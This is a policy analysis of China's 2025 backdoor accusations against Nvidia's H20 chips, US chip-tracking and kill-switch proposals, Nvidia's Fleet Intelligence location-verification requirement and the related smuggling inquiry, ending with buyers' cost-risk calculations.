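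On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, warned on WeChat that foreign manufacturers might deliberately build backdoors into chips, devices or software. It suggested that people in the most sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification.

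### What the regulator asked for

The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives a full translation of the regulator's statement, which is only a few sentences long. It begins by saying that Nvidia's chips had "been exposed for having serious security issues". The state news agency's English version, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), is milder and says the chips "have been alleged to pose" serious security risks. Neither version describes a flaw, a test or an incident.

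The CAC said it was concerned because US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking functions and US experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. The same day, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

The CAC asked about vulnerabilities and backdoors together, which made it hard for Nvidia to answer with a simple no. Every complex chip has unintended flaws, and Nvidia regularly publishes fixes for its own. Acknowledging these flaws could therefore have sounded like a partial admission of backdoors.

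The CAC cited three laws but no particular articles. Geopolitechs identifies the articles that let officials summon a company:

| Law | Article | When officials may summon a company | What they may demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | 56 | Significant risks or an incident in a network | Corrective measures |
| Data Security Law | 44 | Significant risks in the way it processes data | Corrective measures |
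| Personal Information Protection Law | 64 | Significant risks or an incident in the way it handles personal information | Corrective measures, or a compliance audit by a professional institution |

These articles are a poor fit for Nvidia, because they cover organisations that run networks or process data, while Nvidia sold chips for others to run. Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law fits better, because it covers companies that fail to fix security defects in their products or to tell users about them. It allows fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), roughly the value of Nvidia's sales in China every two minutes in the previous year.

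A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but the CAC could have followed it with a formal cybersecurity review, which can cost a supplier much more than a fine. The CAC opened such a review of the US memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, then had to stop buying Micron's products, and some removed chips they already had. Many private companies became wary too. The CAC did not use the term "cybersecurity review" about Nvidia, and no formal review of the H20 has become public.

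### State media's charges

The day after the summons, an account of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, posted a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" It demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company, according to InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide ‘security proofs’ to regain trust*. Neither the commentary, as reported, nor the CAC's statement specified what would count as proof.

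The commentary never appeared in the printed newspaper, according to China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press. Its writer, Meng Fanzhe, posted it on WeChat with a chatty video and did not use the byline that the paper reserves for the leadership's agreed views. China Media Project calls it "an attack-dog tactic". The post was still official, but it committed the leadership to less than the formal warning many foreign outlets took it to be, and it left room for a settlement with Nvidia.

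On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that a hardware backdoor could let someone shut Nvidia's chips down remotely. It also made two complaints unrelated to security, that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and concluded that consumers could choose not to buy it, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

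CCTV described three kinds of backdoor, according to the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通. A manufacturer may build one in on purpose, outsiders may break into a remote connection that the manufacturer provided, or criminals may slip malicious code into an update or a shared software library. CCTV's examples, a Chinese energy company that lost trade secrets in 2024 and a Chinese television brand that had used a tampered component, were cases of break-ins and contaminated software. CCTV gave no example of a manufacturer building in a backdoor, which was the charge against Nvidia.

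The experts quoted in China's English-language press were more careful. *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025), a *China Daily* article, quotes Pan Helin, an adviser to the industry ministry, as saying that "if" the chips really had backdoors, Nvidia would have dug its own grave. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, said that tracking functions were technically possible. Neither said that anyone had found a backdoor.

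### Who the American experts were

The CAC did not name its American experts. The most likely source is the Reuters article of 5 May 2025 about Bill Foster's plan to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting. Foster, a former chip designer, told Reuters that the tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Reuters also interviewed independent technical experts, who agreed. An article in the Chinese-language edition of the party-owned newspaper *Global Times* (2025) supports this reading, since it mentions Foster's plan immediately before repeating the claim about American experts.

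The CAC's description of tracking technology as "mature" fairly summarised what the Americans had said. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, also told Reuters that the technology already existed. Reuters reported that Google tracks the AI chips in its own data centres for security. But Google does this as the operator of the machines. Reuters also said that the technology was not in broad use, and that Nvidia had publicly denied being able to track its products after sale.

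Reuters called remote shutdown the harder of Foster's two goals, and he still wanted to ask chip makers, "How would you actually implement this?" His question suggests that the H20 did not already have this function. The article also does not mention a command that could stop a running chip from abroad.

Another possible source is *Secure, Governable Chips*, the 2024 report in which CNAS proposed operating licences. It says that chips from Nvidia and other leading firms have many of the features such licences would need, but that current AI chips have only some of the necessary parts. A hurried reader could take the first statement to mean that the licences existed.

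Parts of the CNAS report could still alarm a Chinese official who read it correctly. It suggests that Washington could reward chip makers for adding security features by easing limits on their sales to lower-risk customers in China. It also notes that the government would not have to use the features as soon as the law made them compulsory. When Washington suddenly allowed H20 sales to China again, an official who knew of these ideas might well have wondered what Nvidia had given in return. The concession made public in August was 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China rather than a feature in the chip.

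Neither American source reports a working tracking or shutdown function in the H20. The CAC's sentence makes this unclear, because a technology can be "mature" without being in a particular product.

### What anyone has found in the chip

Neither the Chinese government nor any independent researcher is known to have published a technical finding of a backdoor in the H20. Paul Triolo, an American consultant on Chinese technology, said at the time that he was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor because the announcement lacked detail. A reader quoted him in a comment on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

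The *Global Times* article, the most technical of the Chinese accounts, describes ways to build a backdoor. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, told the newspaper that a GPU's driver was an easy place to hide code because it was complex and customers could not fully check every update. He said such code could work out a machine's position from nearby Wi-Fi networks, though few data-centre servers have Wi-Fi. Researchers at another Chinese security company, Qi An Xin, suggested that a hidden circuit could cut the chip's power on command, or that the chip's start-up program could check its location or authorisation and refuse to run, which is close to what Foster proposed.

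Qi An Xin also cited Intel's processors as a precedent. They contain a small separate computer called the Management Engine. In 2017, researchers at a Russian security company found an undocumented setting that turns the engine off, and Qi An Xin said the NSA might have asked for it. The case shows that a chip maker can leave an important setting out of its manuals. But this setting disables a component that security experts distrust, so using it makes a computer harder to control from outside.

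Zhou raised the possibility that American intelligence might plant a backdoor without Nvidia's knowledge, which Nvidia cannot easily rule out. To put one in every H20, rather than in a few intercepted servers, an agency would have to get into the design or the signed firmware, as the intruders at Juniper did.

Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the *Global Times* that nobody could quickly verify Nvidia's denial by taking an H20 apart, because most of the chip's design is secret and its main drivers and firmware are closed. In August 2025 that was a reasonable explanation for the lack of findings, but it is weaker 16 months later, because China has H20s, capable chip engineers and a strong motive to embarrass Nvidia. One of Schneier's readers said that anyone who seriously believed the story would already be grinding down sample chips, layer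 by layer, to look for extra circuits.

Chinese operators could test for tracking more easily than for a kill switch. A chip that reports its location has to send a message through equipment that the data centre controls, and engineers could record that traffic for months. A kill switch could send nothing until it received its command, so clean traffic records would be weak evidence against it. The lack of findings is therefore better evidence against tracking than against a dormant kill switch. It is not conclusive in either case, since an intelligence agency that found a backdoor might keep quiet in order to study it.

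### Security, domestic chips and trade talks

China had reason to worry about American chips in general. Members of Congress were proposing to track and disable them, and the NSA had altered exported equipment before. Two weeks after the summons, unnamed sources described trackers hidden in shipments of AI servers, a story that also appeared in DW's *消息人士：美国在AI芯片货物中暗装定位追踪器* (2025). The report made the CAC's fears look more reasonable.

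The guidance to companies also suggests that security mattered. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports, citing people familiar with the notices, that the guidance most strongly discouraged using H20s for government or national-security work. A government that feared a kill switch would probably start there. If China had wanted only to help Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips, it would have cared more about the big internet companies, which buy far more chips.

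The guidance also went beyond sensitive work. According to Notebookcheck, the NDRC asked companies to stop buying all Nvidia chips, including the H20. Security concerns about one model do not explain such a broad request, and the NDRC usually focuses on making China self-reliant in chips. Xiang Ligang told *China Daily* that fears about Nvidia would speed up the adoption of Chinese chips, while Pan Helin thought they might draw software developers away from CUDA, the programming system that ties many customers to Nvidia.

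American officials had strengthened Beijing's commercial motive by describing H20 sales as a way to hold Huawei back. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he did not want Huawei to have "a digital Belt and Road", according to Fortune (2025), referring to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the American plan to keep China dependent on US technology conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. If Washington expected the H20 to slow Chinese chip makers, Beijing had a reason to refuse it even if the chip was safe.

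Industrial policy doesn't fully explain why the government accused Nvidia in public, since it could have favoured Chinese chips through private guidance alone. The accusation may have made that guidance easier to justify to Chinese companies that wanted the H20. It could also hurt Nvidia abroad, since Pan predicted that customers around the world might abandon the company if anyone confirmed the risk.

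The case for a bargaining motive rests mostly on timing. Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after American and Chinese officials held trade talks in Stockholm. ARPU describes the H20's return as part of a trade in which China resumed exporting some rare earths, minerals that many industries need. A summons is also a convenient bargaining tool, because the regulator can drop the matter without repealing anything.

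China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the H20, according to Geopolitechs. This might have been a tactic to avoid giving something in return for a concession, but Beijing also lost leverage by discouraging purchases, since the H20 is worth little as an American offer if Chinese companies may not buy it. The limits on purchases continued after the Stockholm talks and soon covered another chip.

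The evidence best fits a mix of motives. China probably did fear future American controls, which fits its strict advice on government work. Its wish to help Chinese chip makers better explains why the limits spread to ordinary companies and other Nvidia products. Trade talks may have influenced when the CAC spoke out, but they explain little of what followed. China could have had all of these motives even if the H20 had no backdoor.

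### Later limits on Nvidia's chips

Nvidia has lost sales in China for several reasons, and only some of them involve security.

| Date | Who acted | What happened | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | US government | It blocked H20 sales to China | Export control |
| July 2025 | CAC, reportedly | It told companies to halt new H20 orders | Security |
| Mid-2025 | NDRC, reportedly | It asked companies to stop buying all Nvidia chips | None reported |
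| 15 September 2025 | China's market regulator | It issued a preliminary antitrust finding | A past acquisition |
| September 2025 | CAC, reportedly | It told companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D | None made public |

The antitrust case concerned a company that Nvidia had bought years earlier. The regulator announced its finding in one sentence during another week of trade talks, according to AP's *China accuses Nvidia of violating antimonopoly laws following preliminary investigation* (2025). The case fits the bargaining explanation better than the H20 summons does, but it isn't evidence about what is inside a chip.

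The September order is harder to classify. It covered the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI and that Nvidia designed to stay within US export limits. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that several Chinese companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips before the CAC told them to stop testing and cancel their orders. The order came from the internet regulator, which suggests a security reason, but the CAC did not publish one. Stopping the tests is also odd for a regulator worried about backdoors, because companies would look for backdoors by testing the chip.

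### The H200 and the tracking requirement

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to consider, case by case, licences for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The conditions included tests by an independent laboratory in the United States. The tests are supposed to confirm the chips' performance, but they also give American staff access to the chips before delivery, as the NSA had when it diverted shipments of hardware.

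No public evidence suggests that a laboratory has altered an H200. The risk to a buyer depends partly on how the chips are tested. If the laboratory tests a few samples and keeps them, it cannot tamper with the chips that go to China. If whole shipments pass through the United States, the buyer would have reason to compare them with H200s that never went there. The comparison might reveal an added component, but not a function that Nvidia had built into every chip.

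Months later, US officials were considering a cap on the number of chips Nvidia could export. Nvidia said in March that it was restarting H200 production for China, but in April the US commerce secretary said that, despite the licences, no H200s had yet been sold to Chinese companies. The *Global Times* quoted a Chinese analyst who blamed uncertain US policy and security concerns. Chinese customs officers had also reportedly turned H200s away in January. Officers can block chips to enforce purchase guidance, so the refusal does not show that they found anything wrong with the H200s.

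Some Chinese institutions seem to have wanted the H200 despite the warnings about backdoors. In November 2026, reporters asked the foreign ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does much defence research, had obtained several H200s despite US export controls. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she was not aware of the case and criticised Washington for stretching the idea of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). If the reports are right, the university either did not believe the warnings or thought it could isolate the chips well enough.

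Chinese coverage of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement of 30 November 2026 was calmer than coverage of the H20. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on a large Chinese news site, said that the tool should not be understood as a built-in GPS locator or a remote shutdown system, and that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start or whether it would cover older equipment. In the same announcement, Nvidia created the post of vice president for global intelligence and national security, which is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

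No official Chinese response had been widely reported by 5 December. In 2025 the CAC had questioned Nvidia largely because of what US lawmakers wanted the company to build. The CAC could now point to a location check that Nvidia itself requires some foreign customers to run, although the check would not be evidence of a hidden function in the H20.

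## Nvidia's rejection of kill switches and its later tracking requirement

On 5 August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It was the company's fullest answer to China's internet regulator, which had questioned Nvidia about the H20 five days earlier. Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them, so he was addressing Washington as well as Beijing. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require many foreign customers to run software that verifies where their chips are. Whether this requirement breaks the company's word depends on what Reber ruled out, which was less than his title suggests.

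### The argument of August 2025

Reber starts with the machines that depend on GPUs, among them medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Nvidia's case against building a kill switch into them has four premises:

1. Security should come in layers, so that no single weakness can shut a system down. A hard-wired kill switch is a single weakness of this kind.
2. A secret backdoor is a vulnerability, even if the people who put it there meant well.
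3. The law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not to create them.
4. Optional software is acceptable if the user knows about it and controls it.

He also cites the failure of the Clipper chip, and warns that built-in switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

The argument about single points of failure is the strongest, because it applies even when everyone knows about the switch. An intruder who took over the command server could still shut down the chips.

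The premise about backdoors covers only secret ones. Reber says the controls he opposes could disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent". Under a published licensing scheme, the owner would know about the controls but might have little choice about consenting to them.

The legal premise is weaker, and Reber names no statute. A duty to fix flaws is a good reason for Nvidia not to add a hidden switch on its own initiative, but it is a poor argument against a new law that would change what companies have to do.

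Reber does not discuss location verification. He mentions "find my phone" only as a model that some people propose for a kill switch, and he never defines "spyware".

| Premise | Secret kill switch | Disclosed kill switch | Disclosed location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single weakness should not be able to stop a system | Applies | Applies, though splitting the keys would help | Hardly applies, unless a failed check stops the chip |
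| A secret backdoor is a vulnerability | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The law requires firms to fix flaws, not create them | Applies | Applies only to flaws in the control's code | Applies only to flaws in the check's code |
| Optional software under the user's control is acceptable | Gives no support, since the user cannot choose | Supports it only if the owner holds the switch | Supports it only while the owner can refuse |

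Reber's list of machines also makes the American proposals sound broader than they now are. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act covers only data-centre products outside the United States, which leaves out most cars, casino machines and game consoles. The bill could still cover a server that a foreign hospital uses to run its scan-reading software.

### Replies from the bill's supporters

Supporters of chip controls answer the point about single weaknesses by proposing to divide the control. Bill Foster would share the licensing keys among several countries, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes many separate security blocks in each chip. Both ideas make a takeover harder, but neither lets the owner refuse a shutdown, which is Reber's other objection.

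On secrecy, CNAS had already argued that operating licences do not need insecure "back doors". The June 2026 text of the bill also moves partly towards Nvidia's position. It neither requires nor forbids a kill switch, and it leaves location checks as the main requirement. Most of Reber's premises do not apply to location checks.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly opposed the bill on practical grounds, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives disagreed, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He said they never put anything in writing, but reacted in technical discussions by saying "yeah, of course we can do this".

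This account is Foster's recollection of private conversations. He wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm what he said. His account is still easy to believe, because by the time he spoke, researchers had run a basic delay check on Nvidia's H100 and Nvidia had released its own tool that reports location. The association also represents chip makers that may have no similar tools, so its doubts could be sincere even if Nvidia did not share them. Foster did not ask the representatives why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

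He also said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Such a licence would be a kill switch, so Nvidia has some reason to fear that a location law would be followed by others.

China was a large market for Nvidia before the H20 dispute, and Chinese companies would be unlikely to buy chips that Washington could turn off. Closer tracking could also cost Nvidia sales to middlemen elsewhere in Asia. These financial interests are a reason to check Reber's claims about what is in the chips, but they do not affect his reasoning about single weaknesses, which independent cryptographers who had no chips to sell put forward in the 1990s.

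### What operators install and what leaves the building

Fleet Intelligence, the tool that Nvidia now requires, began as software for keeping data centres running. Nvidia has also marketed it as GPU Health. It is free, and an operator sets it up as follows, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*:

1. The operator downloads an agent, a small program that runs in the background, and installs it on each server that contains GPUs.
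2. On Nvidia's website, the operator creates an enrolment token, a temporary password for adding machines.
3. The operator runs a command that uses the token to connect the agent to Nvidia's service.
4. Within about five minutes, the server appears in the operator's online inventory.

The agent reads each GPU's power use, temperature, speed, memory use and errors. It also reads how heavily the server uses its processor, disks and network, and which drivers it runs, according to the notes Nvidia (2026) published with the code. The inventory includes GPU serial numbers. Nvidia does not list customers' data, prompts or AI models among what the agent collects.

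Fleet Intelligence still reveals much more than a location check alone would, because it records how busy each GPU is and keeps the record for 365 days unless the operator changes the setting. Someone with a year of these records could probably tell when a company started a long training run and when its machines were idle.

The records go to a portal that Nvidia hosts, where the operator's staff can read them. A cloud company and its tenants can each see some of the data about the machines the tenants rent. Nvidia also says it will continuously gather anonymous signals about faults from all its users to predict failures. Neither the guide nor the release notes explain which Nvidia employees may read an identified customer's records, or when the company would give them to a government. Nvidia is an American company, so it would presumably have to obey a valid US order to hand them over.

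An operator can avoid Nvidia's portal, because the agent can write its readings to local files or send them to another collection system. Nvidia has not said whether a neocloud could meet the new requirement that way. It seems unlikely, since an auditor would have little reason to trust a file that the audited company had produced itself.

### Open code and read-only access

Nvidia publishes the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to read, change and share it. An operator can therefore check what a given version sends, or first have the agent write a sample to the operator's own disk. The published code does not include the Nvidia service that receives the data or the firmware in the GPU.

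The agent is "read-only", and Nvidia says it cannot modify the GPU's configuration or operations. If so, it is not a kill switch. Outsiders can test this claim because the code is published, but they cannot test most of Nvidia's assurances about its hardware. A later version could do more, but the operator would have to install it first.

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention a second, "out-of-band" collector. Engineers normally use that term for a connection through the management controller, while the notes published with the agent's code describe only a program on the host. Nothing suggests that the collector sends commands, but a cautious operator would want to see its code too, and would give it a read-only account on the controller.

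### How the tool verifies identity and location

To verify a chip's identity, the agent requests the GPU's measurements of its firmware and settings. The GPU signs them with a certificate stored on the device. Nvidia's attestation service then compares them with the values expected for genuine, unaltered firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day or whenever the operator requests it.

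When Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026, the identity check worked only on its two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on Hopper, the family that includes the H100, H200 and H20. According to the release notes, versions up to 1.9 added basic monitoring for some chips older than Hopper, but the notes do not list identity checks for Hopper itself.

This gap matters in an audit. Suppose a neocloud owns 6,000 Blackwell chips and 4,000 Hopper chips, and secretly sells 1,000 of each. It cannot easily fake the missing Blackwells, because it would need the private keys inside them. For the missing Hoppers, it could try altering the open-source agent to invent serial numbers and plausible temperatures. The inventory might then show 9,000 chips instead of the true 8,000. Nvidia may have ways to spot invented readings, but having an inspector count the racks would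 be more reliable.

Nvidia's documents are vaguer about location. In version 1.1 of the software, the operator sorted machines by hand into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, so a machine's zone was whatever the operator chose. Since version 1.4.1, the agent has assigned the zones. Machines and zones also have a location field, but the guide and release notes do not explain how the software fills it in.

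Nvidia's tracking software estimates a GPU's location by measuring delays in messages between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, which cites Reuters. The result is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, which would usually be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre in Kuala Lumpur from another. The Decoder adds that the feature uses the GPUs' confidential-computing functions, which are also the basis of the identity check.

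How well this resists cheating depends on what Nvidia's servers time. A smuggler could leave an enrolled server in Singapore and have it pass messages to and from a GPU in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. The GPU is genuine, so its signature would pass. If Nvidia's servers time a fresh signature from the GPU itself, the detour adds at least 38 milliseconds to the round trip, which would expose the relay. If they time only the agent's ordinary messages, the server in Singapore can reply without that delay. Nvidia has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell which method it uses.

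Auditors can also learn from chips that never report. If Nvidia's sales records show that a neocloud bought 8,000 GPUs and only 6,500 appear in its inventory, an auditor can ask about the other 1,500, which may be in storage, under repair or sold. Since version 1.5, operators have been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which would stop them from editing the list before handing it over. The signature shows that the report came from Nvidia's service, but not that the agents sent the service accurate data.

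### From an optional service to a condition

In December 2025 Nvidia described the software as "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and said customers would manage the data. It promised better uptime and lower energy costs, and did not mention smuggling. It also repeated that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

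On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it "will require" neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, citing smuggling as the reason. This will let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a third of the number of H20s the company ordered from its manufacturer in a single month of 2025. Most of the GPUs covered belong to customers who signed up before they had to, such as the American cloud company Lambda, and smugglers are unlikely to be among them.

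No US law ordered Nvidia to require tracking, so the requirement is not a mandated control in the strict sense, but the government clearly influenced it. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* explains that a rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies barred from buying them. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence too. A seller that can prove where its chips are may get these licences more easily.

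*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia. He said that if promising to use the Fleet Intelligence tool helped his customers win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". If officials come to expect that promise, the tool will be compulsory in practice even for buyers whom Nvidia's announcement does not cover.

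Nvidia has not said whether the requirement applies to neoclouds that already own its chips. The phrase "Non-US Neocloud providers" could include them, but Nvidia has much less power over them than over companies still waiting for a delivery. The wording also leaves unclear whether an American neocloud must run the tool at its foreign sites.

Nvidia has not announced a penalty for companies that refuse monitoring, but Tom's Hardware reported a link between official partner status and Nvidia's monitoring programme. A company that refuses might lose that status, and perhaps its place in the queue for new chips. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Nvidia would, or could, switch off chips the company already has.

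### The smuggling inquiry and Huang's testimony

Nvidia made the announcement while Congress was investigating how the company's chips had reached China. Much of the inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts New York Times reporting that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and no experience running data centres. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, and later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The US government is investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

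Megaspeed's case suggests that the new requirement may have limits. The company had official status, so the partner programme had not kept out a company that officials now suspect. Megaspeed also reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other customers after Nvidia put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. If that is right, a neocloud that refused Fleet Intelligence could try to get chips the same way, unless Nvidia also bound the server makers and resellers that supply neoclouds.

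Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered questions from House members in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December and testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (CBS News, 2026) notes that he had once said he was certain this was not happening.

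The admission weakens Nvidia's earlier position, though not Reber's reasoning about kill switches. Reber wrote at length about the harm controls could do but mentioned only a general "risk of misuse" on the other side. Huang told the senators that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling in about 2025, the year Reber wrote. An argument about the harm a control could do also has to weigh the problem the control is meant to solve, and Nvidia now accepts that the problem is real.

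In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He added that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. He also said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

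The committee was not inclined to leave the matter to Nvidia. Its chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, also thinks the hearings showed the danger of outsourcing export enforcement to private companies. He wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to count the chips in each data centre.

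That objection is fair because Nvidia designs the tool, runs it and reports the results, and a count that found missing chips could embarrass the company. A foreign neocloud might still prefer Nvidia in that role, because a government that ran the service would see every customer's records without having to ask.

### Whether Nvidia contradicted itself

The requirement is consistent with what Reber wrote about kill switches and backdoors. Operators knowingly install Fleet Intelligence, its agent's code is public, and Nvidia says the software cannot change how a chip runs. Whether the requirement is consistent with what he wrote about spyware is harder to judge without a definition, but the word normally implies that the target does not know about the software.

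Nvidia's 2025 denial of "hardware tracking technology" is also still accurate, but only narrowly. The program that reports a chip's location runs on the server, not in the GPU, but it verifies the chip's identity with a certificate stored in the GPU, so the tracking relies partly on hardware.

The requirement does conflict with Reber's test for telling good software from bad. He defended phone-tracking features as "optional software features, controlled by the user", and described Nvidia's own tools as running with the user's "knowledge and consent". A neocloud that must install the tool or risk its supply of chips knows about the tool, but it is consenting to a condition it cannot negotiate. Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer's remote control for the parking brake. In that analogy, Nvidia now resembles a dealer who makes foreign rental companies fit a tracker, which is much less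 dangerous than a kill switch but still not optional.

Nvidia's reversal is clearest when compared with its December 2025 announcement, which called the same product opt-in, though the company did not promise to keep it optional. Within a year, customers who had accepted the tool as a way to find overheating servers learned that it would also be used for government audits, and they may read Nvidia's next assurance more carefully.

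Reber had called the integrity of hardware "nonnegotiable" and wrote that trustworthy systems "never will be" built with kill switches. Huang told the Senate that, whatever the outcome of the policy debate, "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". An American company could hardly tell Congress anything else. But his statement should concern a foreign buyer more than any of this, because it means Reber's "never" holds only until Congress passes a law that requires a kill switch.

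## Objections from buyers and privacy advocates

If Nvidia will comply with whatever Congress orders, a foreign buyer has to consider how the US government might use a mandated control. The government could gain influence over the buyer without disabling a chip. A company that has built its data centres and software around American chips cannot replace them quickly, so it has a reason to avoid offending Washington. Many important imports create similar dependence, but a kill switch would also let the government disable chips the buyer has already paid for.

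### The buyer's calculation

Suppose that a cut-off would cost a cloud company $1 billion, and that a safer supplier would charge $150 million more over the life of the chips. If p is the chance of a cut-off during that time, the safer supplier is worth the extra money when:

p × $1,000 million > $150 million, so p > 15%

If the chips last five years, this is a risk of only about 3.2% a year.

| Situation | Loss avoided by buying elsewhere | Extra cost | Chance of a cut-off above which it pays |
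|---|---|---|---|
| The government can disable every chip | $1,000 million | $150 million | 15% |
| The government can only block new chips and support | $200 million | $150 million | 75% |
| It can disable every chip, and the company buys a quarter of its chips elsewhere | $400 million | $37.5 million | 9.4% |

Without a kill switch (second row), the company's existing chips keep running, so the loss might be only $200 million, and the American supplier remains the better choice unless a cut-off is more than 75% likely. Adding the switch lowers that threshold to 15%, even if the US government is no more hostile than before. A location check that cannot disable chips would leave the loss at $200 million.

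In the third row, the company buys just enough chips elsewhere to keep its most important services running. This becomes worthwhile at a lower level of risk than switching completely does, so a worried buyer would probably start by splitting its orders.

All these figures assume that the other supplier carries no risk. If there were a 5% chance that it would impose an equally costly cut-off, the risk from the American supplier would have to exceed 20% for switching to be worthwhile.

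The same arithmetic explains how dependence gives a government leverage. Suppose American officials ask the company to drop a Chinese contractor, which would cost it $30 million. The company should agree if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a cut-off that would cost it $1 billion by more than three percentage points. This is true even if the officials make no threat and have no cut-off in mind.

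A government that used this power openly would push other buyers toward safer suppliers. If one political shutdown raised those buyers' estimate of their own risk from 5% to 20%, the safer supplier would become worth its price to all of them. Tang and Tran (2026) make a similar point about China in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They write that each new layer of monitoring can shorten the period in which Chinese companies depend on American chips, and that this dependence gives the controls their leverage.

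### What buyers outside China have done

Gulf buyers have mostly accepted American conditions. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had close ties to Chinese suppliers when the United States began requiring licences for chip exports to parts of the Middle East in 2023. That December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. G42 made this change to secure future chip deliveries, without any kill switch in the chips. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, subject to security and reporting rules.

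A buyer who chooses Huawei's AI chips to escape American control could still face American penalties, and the other leading suppliers, such as AMD and Google, are also American. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would use Ascend chips on a national scale, and her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day. The Malaysian government did not explain the retraction, so the warning may not have caused it.

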